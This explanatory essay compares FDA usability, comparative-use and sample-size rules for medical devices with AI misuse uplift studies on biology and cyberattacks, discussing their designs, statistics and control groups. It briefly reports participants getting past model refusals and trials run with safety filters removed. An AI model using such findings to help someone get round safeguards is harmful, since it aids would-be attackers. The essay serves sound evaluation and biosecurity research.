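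Misuse researchers can adopt most of these rules, including defining success beforehand and letting participants choose which sources to consult. To match real life, they would usually have to allow many attempts, because an attacker can try again. An unusual fault that stops a project for no obvious reason might be the equivalent of a rare scenario. A short study may never produce such a fault by chance, so researchers could plant one, much as the Los Alamos team suggested mislabeling samples.

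### When a question will do

FDA wants testers to observe performance wherever they can, but accepts questions for critical tasks that depend on understanding. For example, if a device must never be used in an oxygen-rich room, telling participants that the room is full of oxygen and watching what they do would prove little, so the tester asks them about the restriction instead. Testers also use questions to check whether people understand who should not use a device, or why they shouldn't reuse a disposable part.

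The questions should be open-ended and neutral, such as "Where would you avoid using this?" A question like "You wouldn't use this near oxygen, would you?" gives away the answer. Interviews can't replace observation, because participants sometimes make several errors without noticing any of them.

Even a good simulation isn't enough to test some devices. FDA's examples are a prosthetic limb, which nobody can fully test under simulated conditions, and a home dialysis machine, which people might handle differently in a conference room than at home. Manufacturers test such devices in actual use, after simulated use has shown that this is reasonably safe.

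The table matches these methods with misuse studies. Neither FDA nor the uplift researchers draw this comparison.

| Method | Device example | Counterpart in a misuse study |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge task | Asking where a device would be dangerous to use | Biology questions, or a written plan |
| Simulated use | Programming a pump connected to a manikin | Laboratory work on harmless materials |
| Actual use | Dialysis in the patient's home | None that researchers could run |

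By FDA's standard, knowledge questions would be weak evidence of how well people do laboratory work, because researchers can watch them do it. Someone may know how to keep a sample clean and still contaminate it.

A coding exercise is closer to simulated use than to a knowledge question. If a necessary task is to write a program that controls laboratory equipment, a participant who writes a working program has done the task, not just described it.

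The early misuse studies mostly asked for written answers and plans. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites two of them. In OpenAI's trial, experts and students made gains with AI that were not statistically significant. The research organization RAND had teams plan attacks with and without AI and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Two studies published in 2026 used newer models, one with questions and computer tasks and the other with laboratory work.

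### Up to 13 hours on a problem

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave novices eight sets of biology problems, ranging from multiple-choice questions about laboratory practice to long design and programming exercises.

The ten participants without technical backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The 47 programmers each worked under one condition, usually on a single task. Time limits ran from 90 minutes for most of the multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for the longest exercise. Every half hour, participants submitted their best guess and rated their confidence in it. They could stop early if they were no longer making progress.

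Participants with AI could use models including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. They could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. Participants without AI could search the web with AI summaries switched off.

After statistical adjustment, AI raised accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The study's headline figure is that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

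Novices did better with AI on seven of the eight problem sets. Their average score rose from 5.1 percent to 27.7 percent on a set about fixing problems in virology experiments, and from 10.4 percent to 41.3 percent on another about handling disease-causing organisms. Experts working without AI scored 22.2 percent and 31.0 percent on these two sets. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the comparison favors the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes per question on at least some of these sets, while the experts had 15 to 30.

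AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a set of questions about molecular biology techniques, the best model alone scored 49.2 percent, and novices with AI scored 25.3 percent. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but a novice who can't judge an answer may reject a correct one. On a set of very hard academic questions, however, novices with AI scored 27.8 percent, and the best model alone scored 21.1 percent.

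The exception among the eight sets was the longest, a virology design exercise. People scored 58.2 percent without AI and 53.4 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which they think turned a search problem into a reading problem. If they are right, much of AI's benefit on the other sets may have come from finding information. The virology result is less reliable than the rest, though, because the researchers accidentally left a required part of the task out of the instructions.

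*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* is good evidence that AI helped its participants answer its questions, but weaker evidence about novices in general, because only ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work. A few participants also found some of the questions posted online, and the researchers couldn't rule out that people assigned to work without AI secretly used it. Most of the written-task participants were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat, but perhaps also less reason to persist than an attacker would. Safeguards did little to slow participants down, since 89.6 percent of those with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

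### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the closest misuse research has come to a full simulated-use test. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial and gave 153 novices five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The cell, DNA and virus tasks formed the core sequence.

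These were stand-in tasks, which are harmless but demand the same skills as harmful ones. The virus doesn't cause disease and can't reproduce on its own. The researchers also chose unrelated biological materials for the different tasks so that the participants' products would not be dangerous in combination.

A stand-in can differ from the real task in difficulty as well as danger. Active Site notes that its virus is generally considered simpler to make than influenza. A stand-in that is too easy would overstate how many people could do the real work, with or without AI. It could also hide uplift if AI helps most with the parts the stand-in leaves out.

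Participants received a goal for each task but no method. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies that included things they didn't need. Their only training was in safety and the use of AI. They could make as many attempts as they liked. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Both groups could use the internet, including videos and textbooks. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group and stopped everyone from asking other people for help. At the start, the AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the final weeks. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block some requests about biology, so the trial measured what the models could offer without them.

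| Task | Succeeded with AI and internet | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favor about 6 percent of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7 percent of the AI group and 62.5 percent of the internet group grew cells successfully, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is less reliable than the main one, because the people who stayed in one group may have differed from those who stayed in the other. The AI group also completed the task about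 six days sooner.

Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a few strong participants can put their group ahead on many steps at once. After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. Their best estimate was that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hurt slightly or helped a good deal.

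Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help.

Active Site attributes the low completion rates to the difficulty of the tasks, the short time and participants' lack of laboratory experience. To explain why the AI group did better on most single tasks but not on the core sequence, it notes that the chance of finishing all three core tasks is the product of the chances for each. So few people finished that one or two chance successes could change the result. But multiplying the figures in the table gives only about 2 percent for the AI group and 1 percent for the internet group, well below the actual 5.2 and 6.6 percent. The tasks were not independent, partly because participants had to succeed at growing cells before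 they could attempt the virus task.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group came to see AI as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Hong and colleagues caution that participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and that they completed separate tasks instead of one continuous project. Assembling DNA was also simpler than it often is in practice. The trial therefore can't show whether a novice could carry out a whole project alone. The researchers also say the trial may be unsuitable for estimating the worst that AI could do.

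### Answering and doing

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the two results and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Both studies relied mainly on models from the first half of 2025, so the age of the models can't explain the contrast, but the studies differed in several other ways.

The two studies also report success differently. The question study gives a ratio for individual answers, while the trial's main result required three successes from the same person. The results look more alike in percentage points, since AI raised accuracy on the questions by about 12 points and the share of people who grew cells by about 14. The ratios differ so much because, without AI, only 5 percent of answers were right but 55 percent of people grew cells. On the other four laboratory tasks, however, the differences ranged from a loss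 of 2 points to a gain of 6, so how success is reported explains only part of the contrast.

AI's advantage also depends on how good the alternatives are. A novice can find good videos on growing cells, but probably not one that answers a difficult virology question. When the question study gave everyone the key paper, AI's advantage disappeared there too.

A third possibility is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, or skill that is hard to put into words, such as keeping a steady hand or noticing that cells look unhealthy. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey this better than text, which would fit the participants' preference for YouTube.

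Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that an unsupervised beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks, and can learn to follow a long procedure correctly in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose an undocumented failure can take years. They argue that the simplest routes to biological misuse require only basic skills, so lack of laboratory experience offers less protection than many people assume.

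The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which many had thought would need a mentor. But few people managed the harder tasks in 156 hours, about four working weeks, which is consistent with the estimate that whole procedures take longer. As evidence that the basics are easy, Jia and colleagues cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly bioengineering competition. Most of these people presumably had teachers, so the figures are weak evidence about someone learning alone.

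Bad advice is another possible explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks. Before assembling DNA by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces and the right method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many people had asked for several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones.

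By the new count, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a method that could work, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. The original count had implied a 21 percent success rate for the manual work, which made that work look like a much bigger obstacle. If all 60 people had started with the right plan and succeeded at the 41 percent rate, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. This probably overstates the effect of better advice, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

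Many of the failures in this task therefore began at the computer, where we would expect AI to help most based on the question study. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the older models performed much worse with badly written prompts. SecureBio, which worked with RAND on this analysis, also helped run the question study. Its researchers have argued publicly that tacit knowledge is overrated as a barrier, so they had a view to defend. However, the notebooks are better evidence of what participants did than the request forms were.

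The studies also differed in how hard it was to write a good prompt. A participant with a written question can paste it into an AI system, and in the question study about 80 percent of participants with AI asked it directly for answers to key questions. The laboratory participants often had to work out what to ask. A novice whose cells are dying, for example, has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it well enough to get a useful reply.

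A question set can quickly show whether a model has useful knowledge and whether novices can get it. Laboratory work can cost more, but it shows whether they can act on that knowledge. In a piece for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, trial co-author Luca Righetti wrote that the trial cost $1.9 million. He estimated that one leading set of virology questions cost $0.4 million, although another biology benchmark cost more than the trial.

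Developers could use knowledge questions to decide which laboratory tasks deserve a trial. But a poor score isn't enough to rule a task out, because people can learn some manual work by copying a video without being able to answer questions about it. Neither 2026 result describes current AI, because every model in both studies dates from 2025 or earlier.

### From simulated use to real use

Even a realistic simulation is useful only if people behave in much the same way outside it. In the Canadian investigation of the fluorouracil overdose, one of the five people who programmed the pump in a simulation repeated the fatal mistake, which suggests that simulations can reproduce real errors. But the investigators already knew which pump, label and calculation to test, and a manufacturer with a new device doesn't have that information. A simulation can also miss problems that arise before the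 test begins. For example, the test for child-resistant packaging doesn't cover what happens when people move pills to other containers.

Measuring how often simulation and reality agree would require error rates for the same device in both settings, and the real-world rate is hard to get. FDA's 56,000 reports about infusion pumps didn't include how many times people had used the pumps, and many errors presumably went unreported. FDA warns that people's own accounts of using a device at home can be incomplete or wrong, and that testers have few chances to watch them there. Clinical studies include more people, but they usually train and supervise participants differently from ordinary users. FDA bases its advice on when to move from simulated to actual use on examples such as the dialysis machine, not on error rates measured in both settings.

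Misuse researchers can't check their simulations against real attacks. Righetti writes in a post for METR that nobody yet knows whether trials like Active Site's overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world. The trials might underestimate it because many participants are slow to learn how to use AI well, and because outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. They might overestimate it because an attacker may have to find a laboratory, buy supplies without attracting attention, and deal with safety filters that the trial had removed.

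Some of these distortions affect uplift less than the overall success rate. Suppose a ready-made laboratory doubles everyone's chances of success, from 5 to 10 percent without AI and from 10 to 20 percent with it. The study would then overestimate how many people would succeed, but it would still correctly find that AI doubles the number. However, if AI mainly helps people set up the laboratory, a study that supplies one will miss that effect.

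Researchers could test their simulations on legitimate beginners, such as amateurs at community laboratories, who learn many of the same basic skills. They could follow newcomers there for several months, some using AI and some not, and compare their progress with the results of a short trial on the same harmless tasks. If the trial predicted which tasks AI would help with, researchers would have a reason to trust similar trials of misuse. This check would still leave out secrecy and hostile intent, but it would cover the learning, equipment problems and months of practice that an eight-week study misses.

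## Comparing people with and without the product

An uplift study of amateurs learning laboratory skills would need a control group of people who attempt the same tasks without AI. A device validation test has no control group because its only purpose is to determine whether users can operate the device safely.

Suppose 50 people with an AI system attempt a stand-in task and 20 of them, or 40 percent, complete it. Whether the system helped depends on how many of another 50 people complete the task without AI. If 20 do, the system added nothing. If two do, people with AI were ten times as likely to succeed. If 30 do, the system made people less likely to succeed.

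Researchers assign people to the two groups at random because those who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Unlike patients given a dummy pill in a drug trial, though, participants know whether they have a working chatbot. Some of those without one may give up early out of resentment, which would make AI look more helpful than it is.

### When a generic injector replaces the original

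Device makers do run one kind of test that compares two products. A patient who has used a brand-name injector for years may get a generic version from the pharmacist, without new training or a call to the doctor. If the generic has its button in a different place, the patient's old habits could cause an error. FDA's *Comparative Analyses and Related Comparative Use Human Factors Studies* (2017), a draft guidance, explains how a manufacturer can show that such a difference is acceptable.

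The manufacturer first compares the two products' labels line by line, the steps of each task, and the devices themselves. If it finds a difference that could affect a critical task, FDA wants it to consider changing the design. If the difference remains, the agency may ask for a comparative use human factors study. In that study, people who resemble the product's patients and caregivers, usually including some who already use the brand-name version, simulate using the products while testers count errors on the affected tasks. FDA keeps this study separate from the validation test, which isn't designed to measure differences in error rates between products.

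The generic doesn't have to do better than the original. It has to be no worse by more than a set margin, *d*, which statisticians call non-inferiority. The test starts from the assumption that the generic fails:

- **Assumption to disprove:** error rate with generic − error rate with original > *d*
- **What the manufacturer must show:** error rate with generic − error rate with original ≤ *d*

The tester calculates the largest difference in error rates that is plausible given the results, and the generic passes if that figure is below *d*. Suppose *d* is 10 percentage points and 50 people use each product. Five make an error with the original (10 percent) and seven with the generic (14 percent). The observed difference is 4 points, but the true difference could plausibly be as high as 15, so the generic fails. With 200 people per product and the same percentages, the largest plausible difference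 falls to about 9 points and the generic passes.

A manufacturer therefore can't pass by running a study too small to detect a difference. In an ordinary test for a difference, 50 people per product would have produced "no significant difference", which could be mistaken for a favorable result.

The FDA generally prefers each participant to use both products, in random order so that practice with one doesn't always favor the other. This design also needs fewer participants, because someone who is careful with one injector is usually careful with the other. In the agency's simulations with a 20 percent error rate and a 10-point margin, the number needed fell from 110 to 50 as each participant's results with the two products became more alike.

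The margin depends on what happens to a patient who makes the error, and FDA wants to agree on it with the manufacturer before the study. A margin of zero would in effect require the generic to be better than the original.

### Objections from generic manufacturers

Manufacturers dislike these studies. At FDA's *FY 2024 Generic Drug Science and Research Initiatives Public Workshop*, Brandon Wood of the drug company Teva said that setting a margin requires error rates for the original product, which generic companies don't have, so they have to test their competitor's product before they can plan the study. Melissa Lemke, a human factors consultant, doubted that anyone could defend a margin that let 10 percent of users go without their drug. She estimated that a comparative study costs about $1 million, much of it to buy the drug, compared with roughly $250,000 for a validation test. The trade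 magazine ONdrugDelivery gives an example of a study that needs 85 users even with a generous margin of 16 points, and warns that acceptable products will often fail.

Wood also objected that the study counts errors unrelated to the design, such as one by a participant who skipped breakfast and got confused. That objection is weaker, because such errors should be about equally common with both products. They make the comparison less precise but don't favor either one. His objection that the study ignores learning is stronger, since a patient who makes a mistake on the first injection with a new device may do the second correctly.

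Wood would prefer something closer to an ordinary validation test. In a case study he presented, people accustomed to other injectors or to a prefilled syringe switched to a two-step injector, and 78 of 82 delivered a dose. He didn't report how often they succeeded with their usual devices, so we can't tell how many of the four failures, if any, the switch caused.

In *It's Hip to be Square!*, slides for the same workshop, Mehrzad proposes testing four groups of 15, with experienced and inexperienced users each split between the original and the generic. She would let the manufacturer claim there is no difference in errors if a standard statistical test finds no significant one. In one of her examples, experienced users make five errors with the original and eight with the generic, and she concludes that the products don't differ. If each error came from a different person, the error rates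 would be 33 and 53 percent, and the results would be compatible with a generic that raised the rate by nearly 50 percentage points. Her design is cheaper mainly because manufacturers no longer have to prove that the products don't differ.

The guidance is still a draft almost ten years after its publication. FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which lists the drug guidance issued in 2026 up to October 20, includes no final version. FDA still refers generic manufacturers to the 2017 text in its July draft, *Biosimilar and Interchangeable Biosimilar Products* (2026). The agency is more flexible about interchangeable biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological drugs that a pharmacist may substitute for the original. For these, a comparative study is one option, but laboratory data or another suitable human factors study may be enough.

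### Reversing the hypothesis for misuse

A generic manufacturer has to show that its product doesn't cause many more errors. By the same logic, an AI developer would have to show that its system doesn't cause many more successes:

- **Assumption to disprove:** success rate with AI − success rate without AI > *d*
- **What the developer must show:** success rate with AI − success rate without AI ≤ *d*

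This adaptation of FDA's test is original, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar. It advises researchers who find no significant uplift to then test whether the effect lies within limits they set beforehand. The test it suggests checks for effects in both directions, but misuse studies need only the upper limit, because AI that makes attackers less effective isn't a safety concern.

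Most uplift researchers assume that AI has no effect and look for evidence that it does. If their study is too small to detect an effect, the AI system looks safe. If the test instead assumed an effect and required evidence against it, the developer would not pass with the same study. Hong and colleagues' results, for example, would rule out that AI triples success on a typical laboratory task, but not that it doubles it.

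The margin is hard to choose. If 1 percent of people succeed without AI, a margin of five percentage points would allow the system to increase successes almost sixfold. A limit on the ratio can instead allow a large absolute increase, since "no more than double" would permit a rise from 30 percent to 60 percent. Developers could base the margin on the harm that additional successes would cause. If 1,000 people might attempt something, a 5-point margin accepts up to 50 additional successes, which could be tolerable for petty fraud but would be unacceptable for a biological attack.

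### The 2024 biology studies

Two early studies show how easily readers can mistake a lack of evidence for evidence of safety. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reported the trial, mentioned earlier, of 50 experts with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned people in each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, then gave them written tasks covering the whole process of creating a biological threat.

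Accuracy rose slightly, and completeness rose by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. An online post sharing the study was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, a stronger claim than OpenAI's. With about 25 people in each arm of each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

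The RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), came out the same month. It compared teams that planned an attack using the internet alone with teams that also had an AI model from the summer of 2023. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, there were 15 teams, and chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 64 percent of the time. With so few teams, a single strong one could shift the average. Another online post, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, noted the researchers' warning that their method was sensitive to the makeup of the teams.

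Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both organizations might have overstated their findings. RAND concluded that AI models don't increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, but it tested only whether the models helped people write a plan.

The two studies had similar control groups but gave their AI groups different kinds of models. OpenAI's participants used a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards, so its design comes closer to measuring what a model can do. RAND's teams used public models that sometimes refused to help, so its design comes closer to measuring what an attacker would have got from the public product at the time. Both results are out of date because the models were far weaker than today's.

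### Anthropic's uplift ratios

In 2025 Anthropic began reporting uplift as a ratio, the score of people with AI divided by the score of people without it. In a trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates worked on a plan for reconstructing a virus, and those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In 2026 Anthropic reported another expert study, with 33 participants. Average scores were 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, a ratio of 1.73. The difference was statistically significant, but graders did not consider any plan fully workable.

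Vaccaro and colleagues favor the ratio because it is easy to understand and has no units, so researchers can compare studies that score different things. They give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect a study should be designed to detect.

Because scores cannot exceed 1, the control group's score limits the ratio of the AI group's score to its own. If the control group scores 0.37, a perfect score with AI gives a ratio of 2.7. A fivefold increase is possible only if the control group scores 0.2 or less. A developer that treated a ratio of five as its threshold for danger could therefore stay below it by setting an easier task or recruiting better-qualified people.

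For the same reason, the fall from 1.97 to 1.73 doesn't mean the models in the later study were less helpful. Developers should report both groups' scores along with the ratio, so readers can see how much room there was for improvement.

### RAND's cyberattack trial

RAND later ran a larger uplift study, commissioned by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 people in a 1:1 ratio to work with or without AI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, participants attempted three complete attacks, presented as cybersecurity challenges made up of linked questions. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

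On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant.

For novices, AI helped most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. A determined real attacker needs only the skills, so if motivation explains most of the effect, the study overstates how much AI would help such a person.

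Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't significant either. They are also harder to interpret than the completion rates, because random assignment made the full groups comparable but not the subsets who finished. For example, if AI enabled some weak participants to finish slowly, it would appear to save less time than it did.

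Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of those had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards. A third group, using the same models without safeguards, would have shown how much of the potential uplift the safeguards prevented.

### Starting a plan and improving one

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes an Amazon study that separated the help a model gives in writing an attack plan from the help it gives in revising one. The participants had a little scientific training. One group planned with the model from the start, a control group planned with only a search engine, and a third group planned with the search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without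 knowing who had used AI.

The researchers compared first-day plans to measure how much the model helped people start from scratch. They also compared the third group's plans before and after revision to measure how much the model helped people improve an existing plan.

The second comparison is flawed because nobody revised a plan without the model. People usually improve a plan when they return to it the next day, and in this design that improvement would be counted as an effect of AI. Half of the control group should have come back to revise with the search engine alone. Varying the order, as FDA does to deal with a similar problem in injector studies, wouldn't work here because people who used the model on the first day would remember its advice on the second.

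On one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions in all four areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but the researchers confirmed meaningful uplift only in the radiological area. Testing the model's answers alone would have raised concern about all four.

### What the control group should have

Most researchers give the control group only the internet. Vaccaro and colleagues want it to have every ordinary resource, including search engines and documentation, so that the study doesn't underestimate what people can do unaided. But ordinary resources now include AI. Search engines display AI summaries, which researchers have to switch off, and an attacker denied one chatbot would use another.

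Giving the control group older AI models measures how much a new model adds to what people can already do with AI. Suppose 5 percent of people succeed with the internet alone, 15 percent with the best model already available, and 20 percent with a new one. Releasing the new model raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, while AI as a whole has raised it by 15. The 5-point increase matters more for deciding whether to release this model, and the 15-point increase for deciding whether society needs other defenses, such as better screening of laboratory orders.

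A developer that reports only the first figure risks the "boiling frog" problem described earlier, in which small increases go unnoticed as they add up. The best design has all three groups. A developer that can run only two should keep the internet-only group, because it stays roughly the same from one study to the next.

Researchers could also let some participants consult a human expert by text. Comparing this group with the AI group would show whether AI is as useful as a knowledgeable person, a comparison that some developers' risk thresholds refer to. The expert group wouldn't serve as a baseline, since few attackers have an expert willing to answer their questions.

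A group with help from an expert would also show whether the study can detect help, as the ordinary opioid does in FDA's abuse-deterrent studies. If people with an expert do no better than people with only the internet, the task may be too easy, too hard or too short for any help to matter, and a finding of no uplift from AI would mean little. Without such a group, readers of the Active Site trial can't tell whether so few people finished because the AI's advice was poor or because eight weeks isn't enough for a beginner with any adviser.

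### Human alone, AI alone, and both together

Vaccaro and colleagues call for at least three conditions: people working without AI, AI working without people, and the two together. Their uplift ratio divides the result for people with AI by the result for people alone. Their synergy ratio divides the result for people with AI by the higher of the results for people alone and AI alone. The table applies both ratios to three invented cases.

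| People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Uplift ratio | Synergy ratio | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 40% | 4 | 2 | Each supplies something the other lacks |
| 10% | 40% | 40% | 4 | 1 | People mostly pass on what the AI produces |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 3 | 0.5 | People fail to ask for, or reject, correct answers |

The third case is arguably the most worrying, because users could double their success just by interfering less. In a study without the AI-only condition, it would look the least worrying, because its uplift is only 3. Something similar has already happened on the molecular biology questions described earlier, where the best model alone scored almost twice as high as novices using AI.

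When nobody in the control group succeeds, calculating the uplift ratio requires dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as infinite and as a warning that AI has given people a new ability, which calls for the closest scrutiny. That makes sense if unaided people can't do the task, but a small study can't establish this. If none of 20 people succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent. And if 3 percent of people succeed with or without AI, a study with 20 people per group has about a one in four chance of finding no successes in the control group and at least one in the AI group. Researchers should repeat the comparison with more people before concluding that AI has given people a new ability.

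The AI-only condition is easy to run for a coding task, but a chatbot can't do physical laboratory work. For laboratory tasks, researchers could ask a skilled technician to follow the model's instructions exactly, without correcting them. This would test the quality of the instructions when poor laboratory technique isn't a limiting factor.

### When AI can do the task alone

As models improve, more tasks will resemble the second and third rows of the table. If an AI system can complete a computer task by itself, a novice only has to ask for it and recognize when it is done. A study of novices then mainly measures whether they think to ask, whether the safeguards stop them, and whether they use a good answer without changing it. These can all change quickly as users gain experience and products become easier to use.

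A developer should then base its decision on the higher of the two results, AI alone or people with AI, and compare that with people alone. In the third case above, this gives a ratio of 6 instead of 3. The developer can also run the AI-only test on every new model without recruiting anyone. The control group is still necessary because most people may already be able to do a task that AI can do alone.

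Studies with human participants would still be useful for the tasks that an AI system leaves to people. Similarly, if an insulin pump calculates and delivers doses automatically, its manufacturer no longer needs to test whether patients can do the arithmetic, but it does have to test whether they can attach the pump, notice a blocked line and take over when the automation stops. In a misuse study, the remaining human tasks might include obtaining materials, doing physical work and deciding what to do when the AI system is wrong.

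The threat actor profile would also change, because subject knowledge would matter less for any step that AI can do alone. Many more people could complete such a step, so researchers would have to pay more attention to who has access to the system and who is willing to misuse it.

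## How many participants are enough

FDA generally asks device manufacturers to test at least 15 people from each user group. Active Site tested 153 people in its laboratory trial and couldn't tell whether AI helped people complete the core tasks. A device test needs far fewer people because testers only have to see a problem happen, while Active Site had to measure a difference between two groups.

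### Where the number 15 comes from

By 2009, FDA was advising manufacturers to use at least 15 people in validation tests, according to Citeline's *Human Factors*, a trade article. FDA explained its reasoning in an appendix to the 2016 guidance. The August 2026 changes listed by Research Collective don't affect the number.

The reasoning begins with a formula for the chance that a test reveals a given problem at least once:

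1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here *p* is the chance that any one participant runs into the problem, and *n* is the number of participants. Suppose one nurse in four misreads a pump's screen. The chance that five nurses all read it correctly is 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent, so the chance that at least one misreads it is about 76 percent.

Robert Virzi applied this formula to usability testing in 1992. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to data on 11 interfaces, including a word processor and several telephone information services. Users tested five of the interfaces, and specialists or other evaluators inspected the other six. On average, one person had a 0.31 probability of finding any given problem. At that rate, five people would find about 84 percent of an interface's problems.

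This became the basis of a popular rule that five users are enough, which had more to do with money than with safety. In one example, Nielsen and Landauer estimated that up to 16 evaluations would be worth their cost, but four would give the best return. They also found that *p* varied widely, from 0.12 for a suite of office programs to 0.58 for a telephone banking system inspected by specialists. Five people would find about 47 percent of the problems at the lower figure and 99 percent at the higher one.

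Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested the rule directly. After 60 people had used a piece of software, Faulkner repeatedly drew random samples from them and counted how many of the known problems each sample had found. FDA reproduced the results for 100 samples of each size:

| People in sample | Problems found on average | Problems found by the worst sample |
|---|---|---|
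| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

A manufacturer that tested five people might miss almost half the problems. Going from 15 people to 30 raised the share of problems found by less than two percentage points on average. FDA settled on 15 as a practical minimum that would find most problems at a reasonable cost, but said some types of device might need more.

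The table supports 15 participants less strongly than it appears to. Its percentages are shares of the problems that 60 people found, so a problem that none of them encountered doesn't count as missed. The software tested was a program for filling in weekly time sheets, and a pump may have more problems that are hard to find. The 3 percent that an average sample of 15 misses could include one that kills a patient.

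In *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?* (2014), Borsci, Macredie and colleagues object that other researchers can't check Faulkner's analysis because the original data aren't available. They regard any fixed minimum as a larger version of the five-user rule. They also point out that a manufacturer can waste money on too many participants if each one reveals very little.

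### Why FDA distrusts the formula

FDA doesn't use the formula to set sample sizes because real tests don't meet the conditions it requires. The tester has to know *p* in advance, every participant must be equally likely to encounter a problem, and encountering one problem can't affect the chance of encountering another. FDA's main concern is that people differ in ability, experience and how often they perform a task. A subtle problem may also be much harder to find than an obvious one.

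Using an average value of *p* can make a test look far more thorough than it is. Suppose that half the problems are obvious and half are subtle, and that each user has a 60 percent chance of running into any given obvious problem and a 2 percent chance of running into any given subtle one. The average is 31 percent, as in Nielsen and Landauer's data, so the formula predicts that 15 users will find nearly every problem. They would actually find all the obvious problems but only about a quarter of the subtle ones, or 63 percent of the total.

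A careful manufacturer fixes most of the obvious problems before a validation test. Nielsen and Landauer suggested that problems might be easier to find in a rough early design than in a polished one. If so, validation testers are looking for rarer problems than the ones the five-user rule was based on.

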